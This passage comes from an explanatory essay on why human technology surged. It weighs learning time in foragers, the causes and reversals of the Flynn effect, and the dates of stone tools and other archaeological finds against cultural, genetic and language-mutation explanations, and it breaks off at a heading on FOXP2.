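But a collecting test leaves out much of what foragers need to know, such as where to go in each season. Kaplan and colleagues report that most young Ache men who grew up on reservations hunt much less successfully with traditional weapons than older men who grew up in the forest. This unpublished comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because younger men would probably do worse wherever they grew up. Anthropologists' own attempts at foraging are better evidence that an adult body is not enough. Kim Hill learned to chop down palms as fast as Ache women, but remained slower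 at extracting the starchy fibre. Kaplan and colleagues know of no anthropologist who has hunted as well as the people they were studying.

Studies that measure knowledge directly have found mixed effects on foraging returns. Pretelli and colleagues found that among the Tsimane of Bolivia, the knowledge needed to find animals had the largest effect on hunters' returns. But *Foraging and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania* found that people with more ecological knowledge did not get better returns. The importance of knowledge probably depends on the food, with strength mattering more for digging and knowledge more for finding game.

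### Other reasons for a long childhood

Foraging might take years to learn without being the reason childhood became long. *Socioecology shapes child and adolescent time allocation* describes two other explanations. Childhood may be long because human life is long, as long-lived mammals generally mature late. Or slow-growing children may have allowed their mothers to have more children by doing tasks suited to their size.

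According to the grandmother hypothesis, if older women fed their grandchildren, selection would have favoured women who lived longer, and childhood would have lengthened too. Hadza grandmothers collect a lot of food, but Richerson and Boyd consider the Hadza production figures implausibly high. Ache and Hiwi grandmothers produce little surplus compared with men. From age 18 until death, an Ache man can expect to produce 21.6 million calories more than he eats, while a woman can expect to produce 0.9 million fewer than she eats. Richerson and Boyd accept that grandmothers may have mattered more when human brains were smaller and children needed less food.

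The brain's demand for energy could also slow growth. In the first year of life, the brain uses about 65 per cent of the energy a baby spends at rest. Between five and ten, forager children gain only about 2.1 kilograms a year, compared with 2.5 for chimpanzees. If the body has to grow slowly while the brain develops, childhood could be long regardless of what children learn.

In *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children*, Hagen (2026) concludes that Kaplan's theory needs changes because people become skilled earlier and children produce more than it assumed. The Tsimane had acquired most skills by age 20, although ratings of their proficiency at producing food rose into their forties. In Hagen's simulations of forager families, children produced on average 60 per cent of the energy they needed. Most simulated populations would have run short of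 food without this contribution.

The simulations also suggest why women stop having children in midlife. With a birth every three years, the average family fell short by 40 calories a day if the mother had her last child at 38, and by 503 if she had it at 60. Families in surplus have to feed families in deficit, but Hagen's results do not depend on who gives food to whom. They therefore support the idea that food passed from old to young, but do not show whether grandmothers or couples provided most of it.

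These explanations are partly compatible. In Kaplan's own model, a lower death rate lengthens development even if the diet stays the same. There is strong evidence that difficult foods take longer to master, but much weaker evidence that this difficulty made childhood long.

### Practising alone and learning from others

A skill can take years to master without being cultural. *Ontogeny of Foraging Competence in Capuchin Monkeys* reports that adult monkeys gathered difficult fruits faster than even nearly grown monkeys did, but were no faster with easy fruits. Adult males and females did about equally well, so strength is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The monkeys might have improved largely by practising on their own.

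Human foragers need practice too, because they can't learn to shoot accurately just by listening. But Scalise Sugiyama argues that they need more knowledge by early adulthood than they could gain first-hand, and cites studies in which foragers learned practical skills almost entirely from other people.

Much of this learning involves no formal lessons. Young Kutchin men in Alaska and Canada learned by watching, trying for themselves, and having their mistakes corrected. Some biologists would count this as teaching if the expert makes an effort for the novice's benefit and that effort helps the novice learn sooner. Correction also makes practice more useful, so it is hard to say how many years of a hunter's improvement come from practice and how many from teaching.

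Late peaks in skill are therefore consistent with both the cultural and individual-intelligence explanations, because people might need decades either to work things out for themselves or to learn what others already know. But the stranded explorers show how little capable adults can work out in a year or two, and young foragers take much longer than that to master hunting and gathering, even with experts to copy.

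The long learning time limits how much one person can contribute to the capability surge. Even with a human brain, daily practice and skilled relatives, a hunter typically needs nearly two decades to become good and often another decade to reach his peak, and by then he has mastered the techniques of only one region. He may well improve an arrow or a trap long before that, since doing so doesn't require mastering every technique. But if learning the existing techniques from others takes this long, no one could invent more than a small part of them in a lifetime.

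## Rising intelligence test scores since the early twentieth century

People may inherit better ways of reasoning from earlier generations, as well as better techniques. Intelligence tests offer some evidence of this, because average scores rose during the twentieth century in most countries with records. Researchers call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who first described it systematically in the 1980s.

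### How a score can rise when the average is always 100

An IQ score compares a person with other people who took the same test. Test publishers first give the test to a large sample, ideally one that represents the population. They set the sample's average at 100 and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, at 15 points. About two-thirds of people therefore score between 85 and 115.

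Suppose that in 1950 people answered 30 questions out of 60 correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10. By 1980 the average has risen to 38, so the test's publisher resets the norms. Someone who gets 38 right has an IQ of 112 by the 1950 norms but 100 by the 1980 norms. The Norwegian armed forces similarly kept the same questions but changed the scoring norm for men born from 1961 onwards, according to *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts*.

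*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples covering almost four million people in 31 countries. Scores rose most on fluid tests, which require reasoning but almost no prior knowledge, and least on crystallized tests, which cover knowledge such as vocabulary.

| IQ points gained per decade | Fluid | Full-scale | Crystallized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
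| Between the world wars | 9.3 (1924–35) | 7.2 (1920s to 1935) | 2.6 (1912–37) |
| Around the Second World War | 2.0 (1938–52) | 2.1 (1935–47) | 0.4 (1937–48) |
| Postwar decades | 4.3 (1952–85) | 3.0 (1947–76) | 3.0 to 3.6 (1948–87) |
| Most recent period | 2.2 (1985–2013) | 2.3 (from 1976) | 0.4 (1987–2011) |

### Why genes cannot explain the rise

A gain of 28 points in a century is about 7 points per generation. Animal breeders predict how much a trait will change in a generation by multiplying its heritability by how far the parents exceed their own generation's average. Heritability is the share of the differences between individuals that goes with genetic differences. If IQ is 50 per cent heritable, parents in every generation would have had to score an average of 14 points above their generation's mean to produce this gain through selection. This would require about the lower-scoring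 58 per cent of people never to have children.

No country has come close to this. Studies disagree on the direction of selection. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* cites a review that found lower-scoring people had more children in modern Western societies, but also a Swedish study in which higher-scoring men had more. Marriage between less closely related people could have raised scores without selection, but Pietschnig and Voracek cite an estimate that this added at most 3 points in 50 years.

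Comparing brothers gives more direct evidence. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, used the test scores of Norwegian conscripts born between 1962 and 1991. Average scores rose until the men born in 1975 and then fell. If genes had caused this, the trend should have appeared between families but not within them, since brothers inherit their genes from the same parents whatever year they are born.

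The trend appeared within families, although the decline at first looked much smaller within families than between them. Bratsberg and Rogeberg then studied families whose first two children were boys. They adjusted for changes in the effect of birth order and for the tendency of a high scorer's brother to score closer to the average. They also adjusted for missing scores, because more men in the later years had no score, and those men tended to have low-scoring brothers. After these adjustments, the trends within and between families matched.

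This is strong evidence against a genetic cause in Norway, but it does not show which environmental cause was responsible. According to *Family-level intelligence and maternal health*, several studies suggest that the Flynn effect in the United States arises mainly between families. Such an effect could still be environmental, since a better-educated mother, for example, might raise the scores of all her children.

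### Schooling

Schooling is the cause with the best evidence. People who stay in school longer score higher, but this is partly because high scorers stay longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined studies of more than 600,000 people that used three methods to deal with this problem. Studies of reforms that made children stay in school longer found a gain of about 2.1 IQ points for each extra year. In Norway, where a reform in the 1960s reached different municipalities at different times, the gain was 3.7 points.

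Studies that compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school found a gain of 5.2 points. Many of their tests covered material taught in school, and none of the studies checked whether the gains lasted into adulthood. Studies that controlled for childhood test scores found a gain of only 1.2 points. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* finds that even this gain shrinks for higher education once the model accounts for errors in the childhood test.

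If average schooling rose by six years over the century and each year added 2 points, schooling would explain 12 of the 28 points. This assumes that the benefits of successive years add up, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no good studies of whether they do. Pietschnig and Voracek argued that schooling could not explain the large fluid gains, since it should mainly improve knowledge. The reform studies weaken this argument, because they found that each extra year of schooling raised fluid scores by about 2.3 points. Schooling still cannot explain gains in children too young to attend.

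### Food, disease and lead

Better health could explain why infants' scores rose too. People grew taller over the same period, which researchers usually attribute to better food. Fighting infections uses energy that the growing brain needs, and lead damages the brain. Pietschnig and Voracek cite an estimate that restrictions on lead added 4 to 5 points to scores in the United States after the 1970s. In several countries the spread of scores narrowed, as one would expect if better food helped the worst-fed children most.

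These causes should have worked from infancy, but adults gained more than children on fluid and spatial tests, so something must also have helped people later in life. Severe deprivation lowers scores, as it did in Romanian orphanages, but most children in rich countries were far better off than the children there.

### Habits of thought and familiarity with tests

Flynn thought modern life had taught people to treat abstract problems as worth solving. He drew on interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria conducted in Central Asia in the early 1930s, many of them with peasants who could not read. Luria told them that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour its bears were. Many declined to answer because they had never been there. When he asked which of a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log did not belong, they often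 kept the log because the tools were useless without it. People with only a year or two of schooling usually grouped the tools together and left out the log.

The peasants' answers were sensible but would be wrong on an IQ test. Tests of fluid intelligence depend heavily on the habit these people lacked. A typical item shows a grid of shapes with one missing, and the test-taker must find the rule that completes it. The spread of this habit would explain why fluid scores rose most. But Luria interviewed people in one region during the upheaval of collectivisation and did not follow them over decades, so his interviews cannot show how much of the rise came from new habits of thought.

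People may also have become better at taking tests. On multiple-choice tests, for example, guessing can raise a score and carries no penalty. Pietschnig and Voracek report that guessing contributed to the gains, but that substantial gains remained after researchers allowed for it. Scores were also rising before most multiple-choice tests came into wide use.

### How high heritability can coexist with large gains

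Studies of twins and adopted children often find that IQ is highly heritable in adults. If heritability is 75 per cent, environments account for only a quarter of the variation between people, and an improvement of one standard deviation in environmental quality raises IQ by 7.5 points. To gain 28 points, the average person today would need a better environment than all but about one in 10,000 people had a century ago, which seems far too large a change.

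In 2001 William Dickens and Flynn proposed a solution, which Pietschnig and Voracek summarise. A small advantage in ability brings a person into a better environment, which raises ability further. For example, a child who reads slightly better than others reads more and gets harder books. If the initial advantage was genetic, the effect of the books also counts as genetic in twin studies. A person's ability also depends on other people's, because cleverer classmates and colleagues make the person's surroundings more demanding. Dickens and Flynn call this second effect a social multiplier.

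A simplified version, with invented weights, shows how this works:

ability = genes + outside influences + 0.5 × own ability + 0.3 × average ability

An outside improvement that would directly raise one person's score by 1 point ends up raising it by 2, because the person's higher ability keeps improving their environment. If everyone gets the same improvement, the average rises as well, and everyone's score ends up 5 points higher. A gain of 28 points then needs an outside improvement that directly adds only 5.6. With heritability still at 75 per cent, the average person today would need outside influences as good as those the luckiest 7 per cent had a century ago, which is much easier to believe.

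The model's result depends on its weights, however, and some critics doubted that real feedback was strong enough. Nobody had tested the model directly when Pietschnig and Voracek wrote. The model shows that high heritability and large environmental gains are compatible, but not that this mechanism produced the gains.

Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna argue in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability* that estimates of heritability also depend on how fast cultural innovations arise and spread. Suppose that only some children in a country go to good schools, and that genetic and environmental differences each contribute 100 units of variance to test scores, so heritability is 50 per cent. Good schools then spread to nearly everyone, which cuts the environmental variance to 25 units. Heritability rises to 80 per cent although no gene has changed, and average scores rise because of the schools.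 High heritability can therefore result from a cultural improvement that has reached almost everyone.

### Are people more intelligent or better at certain tasks?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this overlap as general ability, or *g*. The main objection to treating the Flynn effect as a rise in intelligence is that *g* may not have risen.

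To compare generations fairly, a test needs measurement invariance, which means that people with the same underlying ability get the same scores on average, whenever they were born. Suppose two men, born in 1940 and 1970, have equal general ability, but only the younger one did puzzles with grids of shapes at school. He will score higher on a test with such puzzles because he has practiced them.

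Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, looked for this problem in the Norwegian conscript scores. The test has three parts, on shapes, words and mathematics. A rise in general ability should have raised scores on all three, but the gains up to 1993 came mostly from the shapes part. Men born in 1975, the turning point in the study of brothers, would have taken the test around then. The later decline came from the words and mathematics parts. Nordmo and colleagues conclude that neither trend reflects a change in general ability. They describe the test as unchanged, although the mathematics part had become multiple-choice around 1980.

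*To g or Not to g?*, which analysed 1,187 American children tested between 1957 and 1999, found clear gains, but they were not correspondingly larger on the parts of the test most closely related to general ability (*g*). Schooling may also improve narrower skills. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, followed 1,091 people from age 11 to 70 and found that education was associated with better specific skills, not with higher *g*.

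The objection refutes the idea that people have become 30 points more intelligent in every respect. According to Science Norway, an average person from 1900 would have scored low enough on a test from 2000 for a possible diagnosis of mild intellectual disability. People in 1900 plainly managed their lives better than that diagnosis would suggest, so the idea was already hard to believe.

But specific gains can be real gains in reasoning. General ability summarises how skills vary together among people, and a population can get better at one skill without getting better at the rest. Someone who gets better at finding the rule in an unfamiliar pattern has improved at one kind of reasoning, even if their vocabulary has not grown. It is less clear how far such gains help outside the test. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that had tested whether the IQ gains from schooling themselves improve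 people's health or work.

### Stalls and reversals

The rise has become much less uniform. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a synthesis that found declines in 13 countries in Africa, Europe and the Americas. A 2026 review, *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, describes declines among conscripts in Denmark, Finland and Norway. One explanation for the Norwegian decline is that young people rely on digital tools for arithmetic and no longer know the old-fashioned words in the test. If so, the decline reflects both a loss of skill and an outdated test.

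*Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a meta-analysis from the University of Vienna, covers more than 3,000 score changes between 1909 and 2025. Depending on the ability, the trend ranged from a loss of 0.11 points a year to a gain of 0.30. The researchers warn that a lack of measurement invariance makes these trends hard to interpret.

Recent studies of particular groups have also had mixed results. *No Age of Inattention* (Lesigang, Vetter and colleagues, 2026) compared Austrian adults tested in 2025 with matched samples from the early 2000s. Selective attention had improved by the equivalent of about 2 IQ points, while sustained attention may have fallen by about 4. A 2026 study described in SHARE-ERIC's *Europe's older adults are getting smarter each generation* found that successive generations of older Europeans have kept improving at some tasks, but not in general ability.

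School results have fallen more clearly. In the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds, average mathematics scores across member countries fell by slightly more than a year's worth of learning between 2015 and 2025, and reading scores fell further. These tests measure what pupils have learned and can apply, not IQ, but the results make it less likely that outdated questions explain all the recent declines.

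### Reasoning as something people inherit from culture

The rise in scores makes it harder to separate the cultural explanation from the individual-intelligence one. An inventor who reasons out a new machine may have learned at school to set aside familiar examples and look for a general rule. Earlier generations developed that habit and passed it on, so an invention that seems to support the individual-intelligence explanation may also depend on culture. In the inner-loop account, the learning inside one brain can therefore become more effective without a change in the genes that built it.

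The rise in test scores does not mean that reasoning also improved during the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 11,700 years ago. By then people had spread from Africa to Australia and the Arctic without schools or writing. The modern gains depended on institutions that foragers did not have, and the tests reward skills that those institutions teach. Luria's peasants lacked some of these skills, yet they farmed with techniques that had taken many generations to develop. A Pleistocene hunter who would have failed a puzzle about shapes might have reasoned very well about tracks. Nobody can test such hunters now, so evidence on whether reasoning improved before the first cities has to come from archaeology and genetics.

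## When complex technology appears in the archaeological record

Archaeologists can compare the dates of tools with the dates of fossils. If human power came from better brains, new technology should have appeared fairly soon after new kinds of brain. If it came from accumulated know-how, technology could have changed a great deal while brains stayed the same.

The dates below are approximate, and the second column assumes 25 years per generation. Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. The earliest hominins probably matured faster than people do now, so the generation counts for the oldest dates may be too low.

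| Years ago | Generations ago | What appears |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million | 132,000 | Oldest known flaked stone tools |
| 2.6 million | 104,000 | Oldowan tools, mostly sharp flakes struck from cobbles |
| 2 million | 80,000 | Hominins outside Africa |
| 1.8 million | 72,000 | Acheulean tools, such as handaxes |
| 600,000 | 24,000 | Much longer toolmaking sequences |
| 300,000 | 12,000 | Earliest fossils classed as *Homo sapiens*, and the African Middle Stone Age |
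| 60,000 to 50,000 | 2,400 to 2,000 | Main spread of our species out of Africa |
| 11,000 | 440 | Farming |
| 5,300 | 210 | Writing |
| 250 | 10 | Industrial Revolution |

Farming and everything after it take up the last 0.3 per cent of this history. The oldest tools found so far are probably not the first ones made. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* extrapolates from the dates of known sites to estimate that hominins began flaking stone about 3.9 million years ago.

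The starting date of our species is also unclear. Sterelny and Hiscock (2025), in *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity*, point out that the earliest fossils, from North Africa, lack the round skull of living people. The full set of *sapiens* features may not have appeared until 200,000 years later.

### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured the complexity of stone tools by counting the steps needed to make them. For comparison, they counted the steps in apes' tools, novice stoneworkers' work, and stone flaked at random in experiments. The figures below come from Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) and Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*.

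| Toolmaking | Steps |
|---|---|
| Apes, untrained people and random flaking | 1 to 6 |
| 3.3 million to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago. Hearths, tools with handles and log structures also date from the Middle Pleistocene, which began about 770,000 years ago.

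Cumulative culture could be older than this. Mesoudi told Scientific American that ropes, nets and wooden structures might have come earlier and left no trace. It could also be somewhat younger, because the untrained people were beginners, while ancient toolmakers had a lifetime of practice. A seven-step tool might not have required accumulated know-how, although an 18-step one very probably did. The simplest tools hardly changed after 600,000 years ago, and the increase was mostly in the most complex ones. Some of that increase may be due to the larger number of later sites, which gives archaeologists a better chance of finding an unusually complicated tool.

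Colagè and d'Errico (2025) arrive at a similar date in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*. They judged what kinds of learning and teaching 103 Stone Age practices would have required, and concluded that hominins could explain things to one another by at least 600,000 years ago, perhaps with gestures and words. But this support is only partly independent, since more complicated tools would also seem to need more teaching.

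### Tools that nobody had to copy

Some researchers think that even the Oldowan toolmakers copied techniques from one another, because people in experiments learn to flake stone better with a teacher. Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022), in *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, tested whether people need to copy. They gave 28 adults in Germany a glass hemisphere, a river cobble, a granite block and a box that held a reward and was tied shut with a rope. The participants worked alone for up to four hours, and the experimenters never mentioned cutting.

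Of these participants, 25 had never seen anyone flake stone. All 25 used at least one technique that archaeologists associate with early toolmakers, and 22 made and used a cutting tool without any hint. Participants took 36 minutes on average to make their first usable edge.

However, they had modern brains and had presumably grown up with knives and broken glass, so they already knew what a sharp edge was for. The experiment therefore can't show what a hominin could have invented 2.6 million years ago. But Snyder and colleagues also cite untrained orangutans that spontaneously struck stones against a hard surface. *Flake production* (Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) reports that wild capuchin monkeys made sharp flakes by accident while cracking nuts. Early hominins who cracked nuts with stones might likewise have had sharp flakes lying around before they had any use for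 them.

Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap between African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that hominins ever lost the knowledge of how to make the tools. Either an unbroken tradition or constant reinvention could explain this. According to Ars Technica's *10,000 generations of hominins used the same stone tools* (2025), one early toolmaking tradition lasted longer than our species has existed. Even if those hominins copied one another, they seem to have added little to what they copied, at least in their stone tools.

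### The supposed revolution 50,000 years ago

Archaeologists used to look for a later turning point, the arrival of "behavioural modernity". The term refers to a disputed package of traits, such as ornaments, art and complex tools, that many took as a sign of minds like ours. On this older view, the whole package appeared across Africa, Europe and Asia between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. People with modern skeletons had already existed for more than 50,000 years by then, so some researchers inferred a late change in the brain, which Richard Klein attributed to a mutation.

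McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, replied that archaeologists had mistaken European history for human history. Our species reached most of Europe late and brought many practices with it, so the change there looked sudden. The paper reported bone tools, small blades, pigments, fishing and long-distance trade in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier. These appeared at different times and in widely separated places, which suggested that people had accumulated these practices gradually.

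Supporters of the late date could answer that the early African examples were too few. One supporter, quoted in a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, would accept earlier art only if archaeologists found many clearly patterned objects in deep, sealed layers. This standard reduces the risk of mistaking a scratched stone for art, but it also makes a rare or new practice almost impossible to detect.

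Later work has also cast doubt on a gradual build-up. In *The revolution that still isn't*, Scerri and Will (2023) found that innovations began and ended at different times in different parts of Africa, with long periods of little change. They found no point at which the complete package of innovations arrived, and they consider the idea of such a package obsolete.

Sterelny and Hiscock keep the term "behavioural modernity" but redefine it. By their definition, people became behaviourally modern when their ways of life came within the range that anthropologists have documented among mobile foragers. They think this had happened by some point between about 57,000 and 14,000 years ago, mainly because of social and economic changes.

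Their argument starts with the basic techniques of the Middle Stone Age, which include fitting stone tools to handles and shaping a block of stone in advance so that a single blow removes a flake of roughly the intended shape. Both techniques occur earlier, but rarely, possibly because earlier hominins found them too difficult to master widely. But new tools are also hard to get when only a few people can make them. Children then get little chance to play with them, and a few unlucky deaths can end the tradition.

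Sterelny and Hiscock argue that such causes are enough to explain the Middle Stone Age without better brains. Even if they are right, changes in the brain may also have contributed, and they accept that some probably did. Their argument is more persuasive against the idea that each new technology needed a new mental ability.

### Traditions that came and went

At Varsche River in southern Africa, people heated stone in a distinctive way and made flasks from ostrich eggs between about 90,000 and 80,000 years ago. These practices then disappeared from the site. The Still Bay tradition, also in southern Africa, lasted from about 75,000 to 70,000 years ago and included shell beads, carved bone and finely worked spearheads. The later Howiesons Poort people made beads from ostrich eggshell and tipped their weapons with small standardised points.

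A mutation is a poor explanation for practices that last 5,000 years, or 200 generations, and then vanish. But people can keep an ability and stop using it, so these cases don't rule out an earlier genetic change that made all the traditions possible. Some practices may also have vanished without people losing the know-how, because they moved away or preferred something new, as people do now.

A practice may also seem to vanish, or to start late, because its traces have not survived. Older sites are more likely to have eroded, and smaller populations leave less behind. In *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, Stibbard-Hawkes examined the possessions of contemporary African foragers and found that people with fully modern minds may leave few lasting traces of their symbolic life.

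This is a serious objection to dating mental abilities by the first bead, but it doesn't explain every late increase. Colagè and d'Errico cite a study in which Kelly, Mackie and Kandel tested whether poor preservation could account for the rapid rise in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago, and concluded that the rise was real. People probably did start making more of these objects then, even if they had been able to make them long before.

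### Neanderthals and the toolmakers of central China

By Paige and Perreault's count, Neanderthal tools took 9 to 13 steps to make, and some were more complex than tools our own species made at about the same time. If technology depended on abilities unique to *Homo sapiens*, other hominins should have had much simpler tools. American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* also mentions finds of pigments, pierced beads and burials associated with Neanderthals.

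Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* lived at different times in Üçağızlı II, a cave in southern Türkiye. *Long-term cultural continuity across the Neanderthal–modern human sequence at Üçağızlı II Cave* (Baykara, Turan and colleagues, 2026) dates the Neanderthal layers to between 77,000 and 59,000 years ago and the *sapiens* layers to between 59,000 and 47,000 years ago. Both groups hunted in similar ways, made similar stone tools and collected the shells of *Columbella rustica*, a small sea snail with almost no value as food.

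Kyoto University's *A common culture of cave dwellers* (2026) interprets the shells as a sign of cultural exchange between the species, but the evidence for that is thin. The excavators found 29 shells, six with holes, according to JST, Japan's science and technology agency. That is about one shell for every thousand years of occupation. Scientific American's *Did our modern human ancestors and Neanderthals share a common culture?* adds that nobody has yet established that the shells were decorations. Two groups living near the same beach could also have liked the same shells without ever meeting.

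The *sapiens* layers continue until about 3,000 years after the supposed revolution began, yet the people there used much the same kinds of tools as the Neanderthals before them. So whatever was new in their brains did not by itself produce new technology. The archaeologist Ludovic Slimak, quoted by the American broadcaster KEYT, likewise sees the cave as evidence that modern humans did not necessarily arrive with a superior culture.

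Finds from Xigou in central China further weaken the link between species and technology. Archaeologists recovered 2,601 stone tools there, made between about 160,000 and 72,000 years ago, according to Nature Asia's *Archaeology* (2026). Some had been fitted to handles. These are the earliest known tools with handles in East Asia, where complex tools had seemed to begin only about 40,000 years ago. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Xigou Site Discovery Challenges Long-Held Views on Early Human Technology* (2026) describes two ways of attaching the handles. Several large-brained hominins lived in China at the time, and nobody knows which of them made the tools. If a species other than ours made them, tools with handles did not depend on a change found only in our species.

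This does not mean that Neanderthals had the same potential as we do. Sterelny and Hiscock, who describe the evidence as only suggestive, suspect that Neanderthals lived in smaller, more isolated groups and had less spare food, which would have left them less able to support long childhoods and experiments with new tools.

### Renfrew's sapient paradox

The archaeologist Colin Renfrew asks why farming, towns and cities began only in the last 11,000 years if the genetic basis of humankind was in place 200,000 years ago. In *Archaeological Evidence for Mind* (Renfrew, 2013), he calls this the sapient paradox. He regards early African finds, such as the engraved ochre and shell beads from Blombos Cave, as meagre compared with what followed farming.

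The length of the delay depends on when modern brains appeared. Merlin Donald, whom Bownds (2009) quotes in *sapient paradox*, puts it at well over 50,000 years. If the last distinctive features of our skulls appeared about 100,000 years ago, farming came nearly 90,000 years later, or about 3,600 generations. That is far too long for farming to have been an immediate effect of a better brain.

Steady cultural growth cannot explain the delay either. About 11,600 generations passed between the earliest *sapiens* fossils and farming. If know-how had grown by just 0.1 per cent per generation, it would have increased about 100,000-fold before farming began. For most of that time, people must have lost techniques almost as fast as they gained them, until something changed the balance.

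Larger populations are one possible explanation, since in models of cultural loss, more people in contact can maintain more skills. But most population growth came after farming, so it explains the later acceleration better than its start.

A change in climate may explain the start of farming. In 2001 Richerson, Boyd and the anthropologist Robert Bettinger argued that farming was impossible during the last ice age. The climate was dry and swung sharply from one century to the next, and plants grew poorly because the air contained less carbon dioxide. The Holocene, the warmer and steadier period that followed, removed these obstacles. Farming then began separately in several regions, including the Near East, China and the Americas. A worldwide change in climate explains this timing much better than copying or a genetic mutation, because people in the Americas could not have copied farmers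 in the Near East, and it would be a strange coincidence if the same mutation had arisen in both places.

But the climate was also warm between about 130,000 and 115,000 years ago, and there is no sign that anyone farmed then. The climate may have been less stable in that period, or people may not yet have known enough about grinding seeds and storing food. A genetic change between the two warm periods is also possible, but it would have had to reach the ancestors of every population that later took up farming.

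Once people farmed, several changes reinforced one another. Settled families could keep looms, kilns and other things too heavy to carry, and stored food could support specialists. Writing began in Mesopotamia about 5,300 years ago, largely for keeping accounts, but it eventually let people recover know-how without a living expert. It probably had little effect on crafts at first because few people could read. Sterelny and Hiscock describe a similar feedback long before farming. Once people could make cord, for example, they could use it in nets, snares, boats and bows.

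### How sudden was the surge?

The individual-intelligence explanation predicts that technology should improve as reasoning does. This fits the earlier part of the record reasonably well, since brains grew and toolmaking sequences got longer over the long run, but it fits the last 100,000 years poorly, because technology changed enormously without a comparable change in brains. The genetic-change explanation predicts a sudden rise once the new variant has spread. The record shows no such single rise, so supporters of this explanation must assume either a very early mutation whose effects were long delayed or a late one whose effects differed greatly between regions.

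The cultural explanation predicts the stalls, reversals and regional differences in technology that archaeologists have found. These findings support it only moderately, because its proponents could explain almost any timetable by pointing to changes in population, contact or climate. Its best support is farming and industry, which transformed what populations could do and arose too recently for brain evolution to be a likely cause.

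The surge therefore had a slow part and a fast part. This matters for premise 3 of the inner-loop account, that the surge came too fast for selection to change what people want. Suppose that each copy of a gene variant affecting motives gives its carrier 1 per cent more surviving offspring. If the variant starts as 1 per cent of the copies of that gene in the population, its share would change as follows.

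| Time available | Generations | Variant's final share |
|---|---|---|
| Since the Industrial Revolution | 10 | 1.1% |
| Since farming began | 440 | 45% |
| Since the earliest *sapiens* fossils | 12,000 | Over 99% |

A motive that depends on many genes could shift sooner, because each variant would need to become only a little more or less common. But ten generations is very little time for selection of ordinary strength, while 12,000 is plenty.

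Premise 3 is therefore plausible for the industrial era, which includes Soares's example of the Moon landing and the spread of cheap, reliable contraception. The premise is doubtful for farming and looks wrong for the hundreds of thousands of years before that. Sterelny and Hiscock suggest that the way foragers taught children required adults with unusual self-control and tolerance of the young, and that these traits probably evolved together with culture. If so, selection was already changing human motives during the slow part of the surge.

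## Whether a late genetic change for language caused the surge

A single mutation could have made human power possible even though the archaeological record shows no single sudden rise. Language is the usual candidate for what the mutation affected, since every human population has it and no other living species does. The two best-known versions of this explanation differ over what the mutation did and when it happened.

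The palaeoanthropologist Richard Klein dates the mutation to about 50,000 years ago. He thinks it changed the brain and gave people fully developed language without changing their skeletons. His evidence for the date is indirect. In a 2017 passage quoted in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, he reasons that undisputed art and ornaments appeared only 50,000 to 40,000 years ago, so full language probably did too.

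The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick propose a narrower change, a mutation that gave one person an operation called Merge. Merge joins two units of language into a set that can itself be joined to something else. "Red" and "boat" make "red boat", which joins with "the" to make "the red boat", and so on without limit. Chomsky once dated this step to just over 50,000 years ago, but by 2016 he and Berwick allowed a date as early as 200,000 years ago, as *A Gradualist Scenario for Language Evolution* points out.

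Berwick and Chomsky also hold that Merge first served private thought and only later communication. This helps their theory, because a mutation that improved thinking could have benefited its first carrier immediately, while the first person with a mutation for talking would have had nobody to talk to.

### From sudden behaviour to a mutation

Both versions rest on much the same argument:

1. Human behaviour changed suddenly, long after people had modern bodies.
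2. No change in anatomy accompanied it, so the change must have been in the brain's wiring.
3. Language is the ability that makes modern behaviour possible.
4. A genetic change therefore produced language. Berwick and Chomsky add that it was a single mutation, because there was too little time for several.

Premise 1 is hard to defend with Klein's date, because people in Africa were making shell beads and engraving ochre well before 50,000 years ago. *The mystery of language evolution* defends a looser version of the premise, describing the earliest *Homo sapiens* sites in Africa as remarkably archaic, with continual innovation starting only much later. That pattern is consistent with a late mutation, but also with small groups repeatedly losing what they had learned.

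Premise 2 is weak evidence about what caused the surge, because farming and writing also transformed behaviour without a change in the skeleton, and writing can be explained without a mutation. Skulls also kept changing shape long after the first members of our species appeared.

The third premise is more plausible, since it is hard to imagine people planning a sea crossing without language. But even if modern behaviour required language, language could already have been very old by then. It is also unclear whether people needed speech to pass on their early technology. According to *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, stoneworking experiments have not provided definitive evidence that speech evolved for that purpose.

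Fossils would not show a mutation that changed only the brain's wiring, but DNA might, so geneticists have been able to look for one.

### FOXP2

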